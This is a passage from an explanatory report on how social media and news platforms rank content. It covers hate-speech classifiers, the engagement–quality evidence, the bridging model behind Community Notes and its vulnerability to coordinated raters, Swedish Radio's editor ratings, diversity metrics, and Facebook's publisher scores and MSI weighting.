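People then label example posts according to the definition. Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain only 100 of them. Engineers therefore collect extra suspicious posts for training, but they need a separate random sample to learn how the classifier will perform on ordinary traffic. When labellers disagree, a majority vote can hide that everyone from the targeted group voted the other way. It is better to keep the individual votes and find out whether the definition is unclear or the labellers lack context.

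The classifier learns from these labels. Alternatively, engineers can give the written definition to a language model and ask it to score each post, which makes the definition much quicker to change. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop expected such models to make labelling cheaper and faster, but had not settled how to keep people involved in individual decisions. A prompted model needs the same tests against human labels as a trained one, including separate tests for different groups of people who post. The following figures are invented.

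| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hateful posts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hateful posts caught | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 99 (1%) | 297 (3%) | 396 (2%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 55% | 79% | 71% |

The overall error rate is 2%, but harmless authors in group 2 are three times as likely to lose reach as those in group 1. Engineers can collect more labelled posts from group 2 or retrain the classifier, but they can't always equalise every measure of error. If one group posts hateful content more often than the other, equal error rates on harmless posts will still leave the groups with different proportions of flags that are wrong, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

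Finally, the score has to be calibrated, so that labellers judge about 70% of posts scoring 0.7 to be hateful. The platform can then demote every post above a threshold such as 0.8, though this treats posts at 0.79 and 0.81 very differently. Or it can apply a penalty that grows with the score, which avoids the jump but slightly demotes many harmless posts.

Some low-quality posts look fine on their own. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted content that had already attracted high engagement. A classifier that evaluates posts individually would miss this, so platforms also score a post's source. Facebook has used signals such as how much traffic a website attracts independently and how central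 it is in the network of links between sites.

### Are engaging posts worse?

If engaging posts were also good ones, platforms would have little need for quality signals. Many participants in the workshop had found the opposite, particularly for posts about politics or health and for those that spread through long chains of resharing. The public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected includes internal Facebook documents and academic studies:

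| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to score as low quality |
| Facebook, 2020 | Users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "good for the world" less often than average |
| Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts and links, 2021–22 | 60–80% failed a basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or the content copied |
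| Meta-analysis of Twitter studies, 2021 | Each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12% more likely to be shared |
| Facebook and Twitter posts, 2021 | People shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own |

The last two findings are about language, which is an imperfect guide to quality because an angry post can be accurate. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) measured quality more directly in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, using experts' ratings of news sources. They collected nearly 11 million posts with news links from seven platforms, mostly from January 2024. Links to the lowest-quality sites received about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality sites. Because the study compared posts by the same user, this difference can't be explained by people who share poor sources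 having more followers.

The pattern held on all seven platforms and was particularly strong on Mastodon, which ranks posts chronologically. Ranking algorithms therefore can't be the whole explanation, and readers' preferences probably contribute. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it. The gap came more from well-known outlets such as *The New York Times* performing weakly than from low-quality outlets performing unusually well. The study could not include Facebook, and it provides little evidence about users who share only good sources or only bad ones.

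A 7% difference seems too small to explain why most of Facebook's top posts failed basic checks. A more likely reason is that people who copy proven posts for a living try to reach the top of the feed. An average across ordinary users doesn't reveal much about them.

The relation between engagement and quality is hard to measure because platforms mostly have data on posts they chose to show. If 400 posts are divided equally among four types (engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, dull and bad), engagement and quality are unrelated. But if the feed shows every post that is either engaging or good, the dull and bad posts never appear. Half of the engaging posts in the feed are then good, while all of the dull ones are. An analyst who saw only the feed would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse.

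Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can mislead in the other direction. For example, the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 may have been 70% higher because the feed lacked quality signals, not because it lacked engagement ranking. A platform could avoid both problems by showing a small random sample of posts regardless of their scores, then having people label them. Mosleh and colleagues came closer to this than most outsiders can, because they searched for all posts with links to rated sites instead of relying on what appeared in users' feeds.

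### Approval from both sides

A classifier needs someone to define quality, whereas bridging favours content approved by groups that usually disagree. Suppose a platform has two groups of users, two posts, and data on what share of each group approves of each post.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, equal groups | Average if group 1 is 80% of users | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
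| Post A | 95% | 25% | 60% | 81% | 25% |
| Post B | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 54% | 50% |

An ordinary vote favours post A, and A's lead grows as group 1 gets larger. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates favours post B, whatever the size of either group. Multiplying the two rates also favours B, by 0.275 to 0.2375, but lets strong approval in one group partly make up for weak approval in the other.

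A 2020 Facebook study of comments found some support for this approach. Content that attracted engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language and less engagement with bullying comments. Facebook also found that it could identify low-quality accounts from negative reactions by a diverse range of users, which are more informative than many complaints from one group.

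Bridging also suits the correction of false claims, because it selects corrections that both sides find useful and leaves the judgement to users instead of the company. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that a correction liked only by a post's opponents is unlikely to change its supporters' minds. But a true correction can still fail to appeal to both sides, which is the main weakness of the best-known bridging system.

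### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short notes that correct posts or add context, and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Nobody has to state their politics, because the software infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model, which the team built at Twitter. In slightly simplified notation, it predicts the rating that user u gives note n as:

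r(u, n) = μ + lᵤ + hₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and lᵤ is how lenient this user is. fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single line of viewpoints, so their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. Notes are judged on hₙ, the helpfulness that remains after accounting for these other terms. In the original version, a note needed an hₙ of at least 0.40.

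In this invented example, μ is 0.3, and two equally lenient users (lᵤ = 0) have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8.

| Note | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Helpfulness (hₙ) | Rating from user at 0.8 | Rating from user at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Broadly accepted | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The first user likes both notes about equally, but only the second note passes.

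The software finds all these numbers at once, keeping both its prediction errors and the numbers themselves small. It adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each leniency and helpfulness score, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Suppose only users with a viewpoint of 0.8 have rated a note, and they like it by 0.4 more than the model would otherwise predict. Attributing this to helpfulness adds a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024, while attributing it to a note viewpoint of 0.5 adds 0.03 × 0.5² = 0.0075. The total penalty for explaining the whole 0.4 is smallest when about three-quarters of it is attributed to viewpoint, so helpfulness rises by only about 0.1, and the note needs approval from users on the other side to score much higher.

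After a first round of scoring, the original system discarded raters whose early ratings matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, along with authors of poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. The system then refitted the model.

In surveys by Twitter's researchers, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple vote, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the reduction was 22%. In a later survey, the reduction for the model's notes was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

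### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X displays are usually accurate, although estimates vary. X's own Community Notes team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite an outside study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which examined health notes, reports less favourable results: its automated checks classified 11.7% of notes that users had rated helpful as irrelevant and 14.0% as incorrect. The checks can make mistakes, but so can raters, who judge helpfulness and may not open the sources.

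Coverage is a bigger problem. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, analysed 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years, to January 2025. X displayed only 8.3% of them, and only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one displayed. The post with the most notes was Donald Trump's police photograph from August 2023, and X had displayed none of its 90 notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. X displayed notes on only 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate.

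Notes also arrive late. In the first four years, they took an average of 26 hours to appear. Mohammadi and colleagues cite another study in which the delay was 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

AI has since increased the supply of notes. In September 2025, X began allowing software to propose notes, while leaving the ratings to people. Miller and colleagues report that a year later, 86% more notes reached "helpful" status each day. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. But software can't make people agree sooner, and even in the largest feed that supplies posts to AI writers, the median post was already about three hours old. The AI writer also learns from past ratings, so it will get better at writing notes that raters approve, but this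 will make notes more accurate only if raters keep checking the facts.

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status, more often on posts about health or politics. Once a note appeared, users who usually agreed with its author rated it more favourably, and those who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. When they reran the algorithm without the later ratings from users who usually disagreed with the author, the notes that had lost their status scored much higher. They conclude that polarised rating, rather than poor quality, explains much of the loss. This is plausible, but removing ratings from a note's most likely critics will tend to raise its score whether or not those critics are right, and bridging systems are meant to take their views into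 account.

Placing viewpoints on a single line may also be too simple. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided users politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second division, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful. But two people with the same politics can disagree about whether to trust a health agency, and X's model cannot record that they agreed on a note despite that difference.

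A more basic problem for small languages is a shortage of raters. X uses different versions of the algorithm for newer and less active communities, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.76% of Greek notes were published, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so recruiting raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

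### Blandness, majorities and manipulation

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that bridging can promote generic content with little substance and work against the dissent and protest that democracies need. A photo of a kitten, for example, might win 90% approval from both groups and outrank every serious post. Blandness is less of a problem for Community Notes, because a note has to address a particular post and a bland one would not be useful. For a whole feed, the usual response is to make bridging one signal among several. A platform could also compare posts only with others on the same topic, so that an article about abortion competes only with other articles about abortion. Neither measure helps protesters whose message is meant to be unwelcome to the other side, so a platform would have to protect their posts in some other way. Field tests are needed to find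 out whether a bridging feed improves matters overall.

Other critics suspect that bridging amounts to majority rule. Ovadya and Thorburn reply in *Bridging Systems* (2023) that approval from diverse groups is different from approval by a majority. The invented example supports them, since group 2 keeps its influence even when it is only 20% of users. But they concede that left and right may share a prejudice against a small minority, and a bridging score protects only the groups on either side of the division it measures. Filtering out raters who often disagree with the result could make this worse, because people with consistently unusual views lose their say. Andreou and Sirivianos mention a proposal to weight raters by how reliable they have been instead of how often they agree.

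Manipulation is the most serious objection to bridging, because a group can block a good note just by making one side appear to dislike it. Getting a bad note published is harder, since it requires accounts that appear to belong to opposing sides. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. With honest raters and a realistic pattern of ratings, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, it published no helpful notes at all. The filter that should have removed these raters stopped working because they were numerous enough to shift the consensus it relied on. The threshold depends on assumptions about how people rate and may differ on X.

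Raters appear to have blocked at least one Community Note on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an account that made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drew a note, which reached helpful status about three hours later. The account's owner asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change.

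Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people already use fake accounts to manipulate ranking algorithms, and that safeguards similar to those used against them may work for bridging. Some platforms limit how much reports and blocks can affect a post, or give each user a trust score to detect organised campaigns. X could give less weight to a sudden wave of ratings after a Community Note appears, but it would then be slower to withdraw a note that turned out to be wrong.

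## Using journalistic judgement to rank news

A score for toxicity or for approval across party lines doesn't measure whether a story is important. A report on new pension rules may attract few clicks, so a feed that ranks by engagement may not put it near the top, even if the rules affect most users. Editors judge importance every day, but their judgement has limited influence on a feed like X's, where the algorithm shows fewer posts from news organisations than a chronological feed does.

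Engagement data is a poor substitute for journalistic judgement. A new story has no clicks yet, and as Stray and colleagues point out, readers can't search for an event they haven't heard of. An attractive headline can also draw clicks even if nobody checked the facts in the story. Editors often have duties to people who rarely click, too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that the law requires public broadcasters to pursue values such as universality, independence and diversity, while private media companies mainly pursue revenue and market share.

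Putting these duties into software is difficult. Stray and colleagues suggest that a recommender could deliver a story when its events affect the reader's life or when the reader could help somebody, but they knew of no effective way to express such ideas as an algorithm. Swedish Radio, Sweden's public broadcaster, took the simpler approach of asking its editors.

### Editors' ratings at Swedish Radio

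Swedish Radio publishes about 360 short audio news clips a day from 33 newsrooms. Its editors used to arrange the clips by hand in some 40 playlists. Since 2020, they have increasingly rated each clip before publication and let software set the order. Olle Zachrison, who ran digital news development at the broadcaster, describes three ratings in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020).

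| Rating | What the editor chooses |
|---|---|
| Importance | Extraordinary, large, standard or light |
| Public service value | How well the clip meets a checklist: rarely covered communities, the voices of people affected, reporting on location, strong emotions, compelling audio, ideas from listeners |
| Lifespan | Short (a traffic jam), standard, or long (an investigation) |

The software converts the ratings into points, which start falling as soon as the clip appears. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with strong public service value might begin with 25 points and lead the playlist, but a fresh story of standard importance would overtake it within a couple of hours. Suppose the older story loses 4 points an hour. After two hours it has 17, so a new story that starts with 18 takes the lead. If the editor had given the older story a long lifespan and it lost only 1 point an hour,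 it would still lead with 23.

Importance and freshness count most, and public service value moves a clip further up, according to the European Broadcasting Union's technology magazine, *tech-i* (2021). Zachrison told the Reuters Institute that the system orders news in the app and online (*How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*).

Local desks rate their own stories, because they know their audiences and a central desk might favour the capital. But Zachrison found it hard to get the desks to use the whole scale, and they rated most clips "standard". If every clip had the same ratings, the playlist would rank them only by freshness and become a chronological feed.

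### What the ratings changed

Swedish Radio analysed 32,600 clips and found that those with both high importance and high public service value were listened to 30–40% more, Zachrison said in The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). This is weak evidence that listeners prefer such stories, because the software puts them higher in the playlist, where more people hear them. The broadcaster could test this by ranking clips without the public service rating for a random tenth of listeners and comparing what the two groups listen to.

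The evidence of an effect on reporters is better. Zachrison wrote that they had begun to leave the office more often. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), which draws on observation of the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, similarly found that reporters spent less time at their desks and more effort on sounds that convey a place. The system affected the organisation much more through its rating categories, from which reporters learned what their employer wanted, than through its sorting.

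Some of the changes are harder to welcome. Torbjörn Rolandsson, whose 2023 doctoral thesis also draws on observation at Swedish Radio, found managers urging reporters to make clips shorter and add appealing background sound for distracted listeners, much as a commercial station might. Stories earn points on the checklist for strong emotions and compelling audio, which would also do well in a feed ranked by engagement. Because recording on location earns points too, a reporter can raise a story's score by adding street noise that doesn't improve the story.

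*Managing Public Service* (Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby, 2022) describes how the ratings also gave managers new data about the newsrooms. This could make editors rate stories less honestly, since they would have a reason to exaggerate if managers judged their local desk by how many "large" stories it produced.

Other public broadcasters have divided the work between editors and software differently. *The Nordic algorithm*, from Nordisk Film & TV Fond, describes a Danish broadcaster that keeps the most prominent row of its streaming service under editors' control and excludes all news from algorithmic selection. *Recommenders with values* reports that a BBC team could not find a clear quantity to maximise, because public service values are hard to measure. The editors, who understood the values, first had to agree on a common language with the data scientists, who understood the recommender.

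Rating every story takes time, and a language model could do some of the work. YepNews describes a "Public Service Algorithm" that several European public broadcasters developed together. It scores articles from 0 to 5 for relevance across borders, constructive answers to problems, voices audiences rarely hear, and depth of analysis. Editors then use the scores to find stories. The model can process far more articles than a duty editor can read, but unless somebody supplies more than the text, it can't take into account whether a rival published the story yesterday or whether the reporter's source has lied before.

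### Which mix of news a democracy needs

Swedish Radio's checklist rewards stories from neglected places, but it scores each story separately and doesn't measure the diversity of the whole list. Whether a list counts as diverse depends on what the diversity is meant to achieve. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam and one of Stray's co-authors, argued in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that different ideas of democracy call for different recommenders.

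In the liberal view, citizens decide for themselves what to read, so a good recommender serves their interests and protects their privacy. In the participatory view, citizens need to know enough to take part in politics, so the news should reflect the main opinions in society even if a reader would rather read about football. In the deliberative view, citizens should weigh competing arguments, so they need a balanced range of views in a calm tone. Critical theorists think this balance can protect those who already hold power, and they would give extra space to marginalised people, including those who are angry.

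These views disagree about the right target for a feed. A simple measure is the distance between the feed and the target:

D = ½ Σ |pᵥ − tᵥ|

Here pᵥ is the share of articles in the feed that express viewpoint v, tᵥ is the share in the target, and the vertical bars mean that we ignore minus signs. D is 0 when the feed matches the target and 1 when the two share no viewpoints. Suppose a reader's feed has 12 articles about a proposed road toll, of which 8 support it, 3 oppose it, and 1 gives the view of a small group of villagers whom the road would displace.

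| Idea of democracy | Target in this example (support, oppose, villagers) | D | Articles to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal: what this reader usually chooses | 9, 3, 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Participatory: shares of opinion in the country | 6, 5, 1 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Deliberative: equal space | 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Critical: extra space for the least heard | 3, 3, 6 | 0.42 | 5 |

The same feed is nearly perfect by the liberal standard and poor by the critical one. An engineer can calculate D, but choosing the target is an editorial and political decision.

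The measure also ignores order. If the villagers' article comes last, few readers will reach it, although it makes up 8% of the list. If each article is weighted by 1 divided by its rank, that article's share falls to under 3%. Somebody also has to label the viewpoints, which is difficult when one article quotes all three sides. Many recommenders avoid labelling by measuring how similar the articles are to one another, but Stray and colleagues warn that such measures miss much of what social scientists mean by diversity. Twelve articles about twelve subjects would look diverse even if they all came from supporters of the same party.

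### Seven steps towards a more diverse feed

Stray and colleagues illustrate their seven-step process with a news recommender whose designers want readers to encounter and understand several political perspectives, which is the deliberative aim. In their account, a company's product teams make most of the decisions, but the steps call for different kinds of expertise.

| Step | Main decision | Whose judgement it needs |
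|---|---|---|
| Research side effects | Could opposing views make readers more hostile? | Social scientist |
| Develop a metric | What counts as a diverse list? | Editor and social scientist |
| Consider designs | Change the order, or add links to other views? | Editor and designer |
| Build | How can software score whole lists fast enough? | Engineer |
| Evaluate and advocate | Is the effect real, and is it worth the cost? | Engineer for the effect, editor and managers for the cost |
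| Set guardrails | How much diversity may later changes remove? | Editor sets the limit, engineer enforces it |
| Monitor | Has tolerance increased, and is it still the right goal? | Social scientist for the result, editor for the goal |

The plan assumes that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed. Stray and colleagues report that news personalisation doesn't seem to produce a narrower selection than human editors do. They also warn that showing people opposing views can backfire, citing a 2018 study in which Christopher Bail and others paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans in the study became more conservative. The team building the recommender should therefore test diverse lists on a small group of readers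 before it writes much code.

Stray and colleagues want the metric to capture "productive" diversity, in which people disagree in ways that are ultimately constructive. Human raters judge whether a set of articles contains constructive contributions from multiple perspectives, and engineers train a model on their answers, as they do to detect hate speech. The choice of raters matters because people may find an argument more constructive when they agree with it. An editor should recruit raters from several political camps and check whether the camps rate the same set differently.

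The simplest design puts related articles from other viewpoints below each story, which leaves the ranking unchanged but is easy for readers to ignore. Stray and colleagues assume that the team decides to change the ranking instead. This creates an engineering problem because the software must then score whole lists, and there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 articles from 500, far too many to score. An engineer might instead build the list by repeatedly adding the article that best combines relevance with a new perspective, which is fast but can miss the best list.

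The team tests the new ranking on old data, then on a small group of users. Suppose raters find 50% of the new lists diverse, compared with 40% before, but reading time falls by 1%. The team can use statistics to check whether these changes are larger than chance would produce, but the people responsible for journalism, revenue and the product still have to negotiate whether the extra diversity is worth the lost reading time.

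After the launch, other teams will keep changing the recommender, and some of their changes will reduce diversity by accident. A guardrail limits how much each change may reduce it. But if the limit is one percentage point, ten changes could undo the whole improvement without breaking the rule. The company therefore also needs a minimum for the overall level, say 48%.

Monitoring can show that lists remain diverse but readers have not become more tolerant. This is plausible, because reducing like-minded posts on Facebook in 2020 did not change users' attitudes. Stray and colleagues recommend surveying affective polarization and using long interviews or observation to learn what the change means to readers. If tolerance doesn't increase, an editor could still defend the diverse feed on the participatory ground that citizens ought to know what others think, but the company should then admit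 that its reason has changed.

### Building a news recommender for research

The seven steps are for a company that already has a working recommender, with data and users. A group of American universities has tried to build one from published research. Their platform, POPROX, has sent subscribers a daily personalised newsletter of Associated Press stories since January 2025, and outside researchers can run experiments on it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the literature was less useful than the team had hoped.

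As a new platform, POPROX had no click history, so the team trained its model on a public dataset from another news service. Because the two services label topics and people differently, the model could learn only from headlines. It does not use most of the information that Associated Press journalists attach to each story, and it seems to favour some topics over others.

New subscribers wanted to choose topics immediately, but the team found no research on combining such choices with clicks. The team let them rate 14 topics on a five-point scale, then gave the model a written definition of each topic as though it were a headline. The method works acceptably for people with narrow interests. For everyone else, the team has no good way to test whether the newsletter reflects their choices, and still judges the results largely by reading them.

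POPROX also lacks the kind of rating that Swedish Radio's editors provide. The Associated Press sends its ten top stories for each of several subjects but no list of the day's top stories overall, so the team can't simply put the most important news first. For now, the newsletter is one personalised list, and the agency's editors influence it mostly by choosing which stories to publish. A "Top News" section would help, but researchers' standard accuracy tests are designed for a single list. Published methods for improving fairness and diversity are also hard to combine, because many of them rearrange the list at the same final stage and can undo one another's changes.

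Surveys have also been disappointing. Many subscribers read the headlines without clicking, so the team needs to ask whether they are satisfied, but very few answer the short weekly questionnaire. Higley and colleagues are considering paying people to respond. They urge researchers to test whole systems and to check which readers and topics a recommender serves badly.

More sophisticated software would not necessarily have helped. When Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested recommenders for the German public broadcaster ARD's video service, a modern neural network performed best on past data, but an older, simpler method did better with live users on both engagement and measures of public value. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) found that news organisations in the Netherlands tend to favour technical features that suit immediate business goals, which they attribute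 to practical constraints and not to ill will.

### Scoring publishers at Facebook

Editors can rate 360 clips a day, but a social media platform has far more news posts than any newsroom could assess. The platform can instead score publishers and apply each publisher's score to everything it posts. Facebook did this with an internal measure called "news ecosystem quality", which drew on signals about the quality of a publisher's journalism. The measure usually had only a small effect on the feed.

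In November 2020, *The New York Times* reported that a few days after the US presidential election, as false claims of fraud spread, Mark Zuckerberg had agreed to give the score more weight. Large news organisations such as CNN, NPR and the *Times* became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Facebook said it had always been temporary and reversed it in December.

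Facebook made other emergency changes around the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the publisher scores contributed to the fall in misinformation that Bagchi and colleagues found. In the following invented example, each post's total is its predicted engagement plus the publisher's weighted quality score.

| Publisher | Predicted engagement | Quality | Total, weight 0.05 | Total, weight 0.20 |
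|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan page | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| National newspaper | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| New local site, scored as 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The same site, scored as average | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

With the higher weight, the newspaper overtakes the partisan page, but the local site does not. The local site also falls further behind the newspaper, even if the platform assumes the site's quality is average.

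### Who rates the publishers

A platform could ask the public to rate publishers instead of judging them itself. In a 2019 study that Stray and colleagues cite as an example of a credibility signal, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news websites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. But when the researchers gave both parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

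This is a strong result, but the method disadvantages small outlets. The ratings became much less accurate when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who did not know the site they were rating. Much of the crowd's success therefore came from distrusting unfamiliar names, which helps screen out fake news sites but also penalizes an honest newspaper that opened last month. Professional raters can read an unfamiliar site before judging it, but the site goes unrated until they get to it, and critics will ask whether the raters' politics influence their judgements.

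A platform can reduce the harm by showing posts from unrated outlets to a small random sample of users and rating the outlets that attract readers. It can also judge working methods, such as whether an outlet names its owners and corrects its errors, because a new outlet can meet these standards from its first day. However, an outlet can easily imitate these methods, and they don't reveal whether its reporting is true. Even a respected newspaper sometimes publishes a false story, and a high publisher score will help that story spread.

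The press also has reason to worry about its independence. *Editorial independence in an automated media system* (2021) points out that newsrooms that automate their work become more dependent on outside engineers, data suppliers and platforms. A secret publisher score increases this dependence. If a newspaper lost half its Facebook readers after investigating Facebook, neither its editor nor the public could tell whether the score was responsible. An outside body could rate publishers under public criteria and let them appeal, though the platform would still decide how much weight the ratings get.

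Publishers could keep more control if platforms ranked news using the publishers' own ratings, as Swedish Radio does with ratings from its local desks. But competing publishers don't share an employer and a purpose as those desks do, and they would soon give every story the top rating. A platform could prevent this by limiting how many top ratings each publisher could give a week. Editors would then decide which of their own stories mattered most, but the platform would still have to set the limit for each publisher, from a village newspaper to the BBC.

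## Putting the measures into the ranking formula

A predicted survey answer, a toxicity score or an editor's rating affects a feed only after engineers give it a weight in the ranking formula. The weight has to be large enough to change the order of the posts, and the measure has to reflect the value the company meant to serve. Facebook has got both wrong, and its leaked internal documents show how it happened.

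### How large the weight must be

Suppose a platform ranks posts by predicted likes, with a weight of 1, and predicted comments, with a weight of 30 (both figures are invented). It then adds a "worth my time" score, which a model predicts from earlier survey answers.

| Post | Like rate | Comment rate | "Worth my time" | Engagement only | Survey weight 1 | Survey weight 2 | Survey weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
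| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 1.76 | 2.46 |
| Order | | | | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, C, A |

A survey weight of 1 would leave these three posts in the same order, even though the company could truthfully say that its feed takes account of what people find worthwhile. Post A leads post B by 0.55 on engagement and trails it by 0.30 on the survey score, so B overtakes A only if the weight is above 0.55 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.8. Post C, which has the highest survey score, needs a weight above 3.4 to reach the top.

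A suitable weight therefore depends on how widely each score varies as well as how much the company cares about it. This is a particular problem for survey scores, because a weak model's predictions stay close to the average. If predicted and actual answers correlate at 0.2, as one platform told Cunningham and colleagues, well-calibrated predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers. If the survey scores in the table were a fifth as far apart, they would need a weight of more than 9 for B to overtake A.

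Engineers can also give a value more influence on the ranking by lowering the weights on other signals. If they leave the survey weight at 1 and cut the comment weight from 30 to 10, the order becomes B, C, A, just as it does with a survey weight of 3.

In 2019, Facebook discovered that some of its penalties were too weak, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* report on the leaked documents. The company could demote a post it considered bad by halving its score. This worked for the average post, which scored a few hundred. But a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, enough to stay at the top of the feed even after halving. Capping scores would have helped, as would moving a post down a set number of places.

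### The research behind Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would give priority to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), saying that its aim was well-being. A month earlier, two Facebook researchers had argued in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017) that the effects of social media depend on how people use it. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. These benefits were greater when people interacted with close friends, and broadcasting updates to everyone was not enough to produce them.

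This evidence favoured personal contact between people who know each other rather than activity in general. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, described the new ranking in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. It would also put friends and family ahead of publishers and businesses, whose posts would lose less reach if they started conversations between friends. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

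The company had a business reason too. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A feed that encouraged conversation could serve both aims, as long as the conversations were good for the people having them.

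### Turning friendship into points

Facebook gave itself little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction was worth. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

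On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a reply to an event invitation was worth 15. A comment of at least five different words, a substantial message, or a substantial reshare was worth 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on the users' relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

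The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the scale gave more weight to the type. A comment earned 30 times as many points as a like, while an interaction with a friend earned only about 3 times as many as one with a stranger, if interactions between friends counted in full. A stranger's five-word insult was therefore worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. The experiments with extra likes and comments also measured what makes people post more, which was Facebook's business problem, rather than what makes them feel better.

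### What staff, publishers and parties saw

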